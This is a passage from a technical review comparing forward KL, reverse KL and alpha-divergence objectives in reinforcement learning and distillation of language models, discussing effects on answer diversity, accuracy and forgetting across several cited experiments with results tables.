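| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α = 1 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.75 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.25 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
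| α = 0.04 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.03 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| α = 0.001 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

As α falls from 1 towards 0, pass@1 rises by about 10 points, pass@256 falls by about 6, and the proofs use a smaller variety of lemmas. With only 200 test problems, small differences in pass@256 mean little. The 4.5-point gap between α = 0.04 and α = 0.03 is nine problems, and is unlikely to be caused by such a small change in α. The overall trend is more convincing, and it shows that the divergence can affect diversity when the target stays the same.

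The experiment doesn't test reverse KL itself, however. A language model gives every text some probability, and the filtered target gives wrong answers none, so the reverse KL is always infinite. Kruszewski and colleagues prove a formula that shows what happens just short of that limit. In Minka's convention, if a is the model's accuracy and π_c is its distribution over correct answers, then

D_α(p||π) = ( 1 − a^(1−α) ) / ( α(1−α) ) + a^(1−α) D_α(p||π_c)

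The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises dividing probability among the correct ones differently from the target. As α approaches zero, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite.

Suppose the target gives two correct answers equal probability. One model is right 60% of the time and gives the two answers equally often. Another is right 95% of the time, but 99% of its correct answers are the same one.

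| α | Divergence of the varied model | Divergence of the accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 4.10 | 1.14 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 51 |

At α = 0.001, nearly all of the accurate model's divergence comes from its 5% of wrong answers, and the lopsided split adds less than 1. Training with α this small therefore does little to counteract the drift between equally rewarded answers, much like training without a KL penalty. A tilted target with a moderate β might give a different result, because its reverse KL is finite.

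The GRPO run with a penalty is a partial test of this. At β = 0.1, the tilted target multiplies the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000, so it is almost the same as the filtered target. The run nearly matched forward KL on pass@1 and pass@256. However, the run may not have used a true reverse-KL penalty, because Tang and Munos found that the published GRPO pseudocode produces the gradient of a forward-KL penalty. The model also stopped far from its target, which would be right almost every time on any problem the reference model can sometimes solve.

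Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the target, causes the loss of diversity. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether the divergences have different optima within the model's limits or only lead training along different paths. They suggest starting near forward KL and gradually moving towards reverse KL. If the final model were more varied than one trained near reverse KL from the start, the path would matter.

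### What extra coverage is worth

Which model is better depends on how many attempts a user can make. In the Lean experiment, GRPO without a penalty did much better on the first attempt, but the untrained model had caught up by 16 attempts. Extra coverage is useful for theorem proving because Lean rejects wrong proofs automatically and one valid proof is enough. Someone who reads a single answer and can't check it would be better off with the more accurate model.

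Accuracy and coverage trade off only because real models do not exactly match the filtered target, and α determines which kind of error the objective penalizes more.

### The tilted target and older samples

Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, compare divergences on the tilted target π*. They define a loss for each answer in terms of Δ = log π(y) − log π*(y). In Minka's convention, the loss for an alpha-divergence is

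L_α(Δ) = ( e^(−αΔ) + αΔ − 1 ) / α²

As α approaches zero, this becomes the squared loss Δ²/2, which Tang and Munos found gives the gradient of reverse KL. For forward KL, the loss is 16.1 if an answer is about 20 times too rare (Δ = −3) and 2.05 if it is about 20 times too common (Δ = 3). For reverse KL, it is 4.5 in both cases.

These losses also work with samples from an older version of the model, which is useful because large training systems often generate answers on separate machines that lag behind the latest model. Every Δ is zero at the target, so the minimum is the same wherever the samples come from, provided they can include every answer the target can give.

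A small β causes numerical trouble. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the exponential can reach e²⁰⁰. Fawkes and Hartford therefore apply the loss to βΔ and divide the result by β. This changes the divergence more than the labels suggest. For forward KL, the modified loss is

( e^(−βΔ) + βΔ − 1 ) / β = β L_β(Δ)

Apart from its scale, this is the loss for an alpha-divergence with α = β. At β = 0.005, the "forward KL" loss is therefore very close to reverse KL on Minka's scale, although the two can still behave differently when Δ is in the hundreds.

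They used these modified losses to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on mathematics problems, using samples from 50 steps earlier. They ran each setting with three random seeds. There was a trade-off between entropy and reward, and the forward-KL loss favoured entropy. This is evidence that the choice of divergence has an effect when the target is fixed. But it is weaker evidence than the Lean experiment, because entropy is a poor guide to solution diversity.

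Wang varied α during training, starting closer to forward KL and moving towards reverse KL only while the model was confident and improving. In a small test on Qwen3-1.7B, this method performed about as well as the others. Values of α below about 0.3 consistently led to entropy collapse without a clear gain in reward.

### Rehearsing old answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL for both lost diversity and forgetting. Their method, DPH-RL, changes the data as well as the divergence. Before training, the reference model answers each problem eight times. Problems it nearly always solves go into an easy set, and the rest go into a hard set. The model trains on the hard set using reward, with no divergence penalty. On the easy set, it trains to stay close to the reference model, using correct answers stored in advance. With forward KL, training on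 the easy set amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's answers.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries for the Bird benchmark. They then tested it on Bird, Spider (another SQL benchmark), and six sets of mathematics problems. The reverse-KL baseline applied its penalty to all the problems, using new samples from the model, while the alpha-divergences and forward KL used the stored answers.

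| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL, new samples | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| α = 0.2, stored answers | 60.1% | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| α = 0.5, stored answers | 60.8% | 69.8% | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| α = 0.8, stored answers | 60.5% | 70.4% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
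| Forward KL, stored answers | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

The reverse-KL and forward-KL rows differ in two ways, so the last four rows, which use the same stored answers and penalty weight, are a better test. From α = 0.2 to forward KL, pass@16 rises steadily on both SQL benchmarks, by 2.5 points on Bird and 5.6 on Spider, while single-answer accuracy on Bird barely changes. Changing the divergence in the penalty still changes the optimum of the whole objective, whereas the target was fixed in the Lean experiment.

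On mathematics, forward KL scores 12.5 points above the reverse-KL baseline, and α = 0.2 with stored answers scores 9.4 points above it. Most of the gap therefore appears before the divergence gets close to forward KL, which suggests that the stored answers matter more than the choice of divergence. A run that applies reverse KL to the same stored answers would help test this, and could be done by averaging (π/π₀) log(π/π₀) over them.

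The baseline may also have used the gradient of a forward-KL penalty, since Li, Zhou and colleagues say that it follows the standard GRPO implementation. This might help explain why it matched forward KL on Bird, but not why it lost more mathematical ability than training with no penalty.

The choice of problems to rehearse had as large an effect as the choice of divergence. The best version on Bird used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It reached 62.8% accuracy with one answer and a pass@16 of 72.4%. When the same method used every problem for both parts of the training, pass@16 rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model's, but accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%.

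The gains were smaller in mathematics training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, forward KL on stored answers reached an average pass@k of 70.4%, compared with 67.7% for GRPO and 68.0% for the reverse-KL baseline. Its average accuracy on a single sample was 41.4%, equal to GRPO's and above the reverse-KL baseline's 40.6%, so it improved coverage without making individual answers less accurate.

### Changing the target instead

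FlowRL, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps reverse KL but changes the target. GRPO without a penalty trains the model only to maximise the average reward, while FlowRL trains it to match a distribution in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. A second network learns the normalising constant. The loss is a squared difference of log probabilities, like Δ²/2 above.

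Zhu and colleagues reported that FlowRL scored about 10 points higher than GRPO on average on mathematics benchmarks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, ran both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that GRPO scored higher, with an average accuracy of 42.5% compared with 40.2% for FlowRL. A gain from FlowRL would show that a better target can help without replacing reverse KL, but the evidence is mixed.

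Li, Li and colleagues propose DMPO as an approximation to forward KL. For each group of eight sampled answers, they define target shares proportional to exp(15 × reward). They keep the ordinary GRPO objective and add a loss that compares these shares with the model's. The loss is a squared error because forward KL can produce very large gradients.

DMPO therefore changes both the target and the measure of fit, and both differ from those in the earlier forward-KL experiments. Its target does not depend on the reference model, so two answers with equal rewards get equal shares, however rare one was at the start. An answer that does not appear in the group gets no share.

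DMPO also computes the model's shares from the average log probability per token, rather than from the probability of the whole answer, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Suppose two 400-token answers have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The target makes the better one e^1.5 (about 4.5) times as likely. To match this, the model would have to give the better answer an average log probability per token that is 1.5 higher, which would make the whole answer e^600 times as likely. Reducing the loss therefore does not necessarily bring the model closer to sampling answers in the target's proportions.

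The main test uses visual versions of ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The success rate is the share of solutions that are valid. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero.

| Method | Success rate | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% |
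| DMPO's matching loss without GRPO | 57.1% | 38.5% |
| DMPO with Jensen–Shannon divergence | 57.4% | 38.6% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% |

The full method clearly did best, but the matching loss alone had almost the same quality ratio as GRPO. So did the version that replaced the squared error with a standard divergence. These results are poor evidence that moving from reverse to forward KL caused the gain.

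Li, Li and colleagues report success and quality for up to 16 attempts instead of pass@k. At 16 attempts, the quality ratio was 58.3% for DMPO and 51.9% for GRPO, so extra attempts still found better solutions. DMPO's higher ratio could also come from being better at finding one good solution, and its token entropy was lower than GRPO's. On mathematics, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5%, two points above GRPO's, but accuracy does not measure how many different solutions a model can find.

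### When a student cannot cover its teacher

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The standard method minimises forward KL on the teacher's answers. If the student cannot represent everything the teacher does, trying to cover all of it may make the student produce bad answers.

Suppose a teacher proves a theorem by induction half the time and by contradiction the other half, and a student is too limited to keep track of which method it has started. If the student minimises forward KL, it begins with each method half the time and continues with each half the time, so half of its proofs mix the two and fail. A student that minimises reverse KL uses only one method, so all its proofs are valid, but it loses half of the teacher's variety. Dymetman's small sequence model had the same difficulty with forward KL.

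Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) made this argument for reverse KL in *MiniLLM*. Their students, which had 120 million to 13 billion parameters, gave more precise answers of higher overall quality than students trained by standard distillation. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab used reverse KL on the student's own answers, with the teacher scoring every token. An 8-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 60% to 70% after supervised fine-tuning had levelled off.

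These comparisons change the training data as well as the divergence. In standard distillation, the student learns from the teacher's answers, so it isn't shown how to recover from mistakes that only the student makes. With reverse KL, it learns from its own answers, including the mistakes. Part of the benefit may come from this change in samples rather than from the direction of the divergence.

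### Forgetting and the source of the answers

Training on a model's own samples may also help the model retain old skills. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in both Llama and Qwen models, with equal or better performance on the new task. They attribute the difference to training on the model's own samples, and found that the KL penalty did not cause it.

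A model with one mode for old knowledge and another for the new task illustrates why reverse KL may preserve old knowledge better than forward KL. Minimising forward KL to data from the new task requires the model to cover those data, which may take probability from the old mode. Minimising reverse KL can move the new mode towards the data and leave the old one unchanged.

Forward KL prevented forgetting in experiments by Li, Zhou and colleagues. This seems to be the opposite result, but the two studies applied forward KL to different data. Chen, Razin and colleagues used examples of a new task, which contain nothing about the old skills. Li, Zhou and colleagues used the reference model's own earlier answers, which were already likely under the model when training began, so learning from them required little change.

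Covering old answers is also unlikely to fully explain the mathematics results of Li, Zhou and colleagues. All the stored answers were SQL queries, so the forward-KL loss did not directly penalise the model for losing mathematical solutions. More probably, rehearsing familiar answers limited how much training changed the model overall, which preserved its mathematical skills as a side effect.
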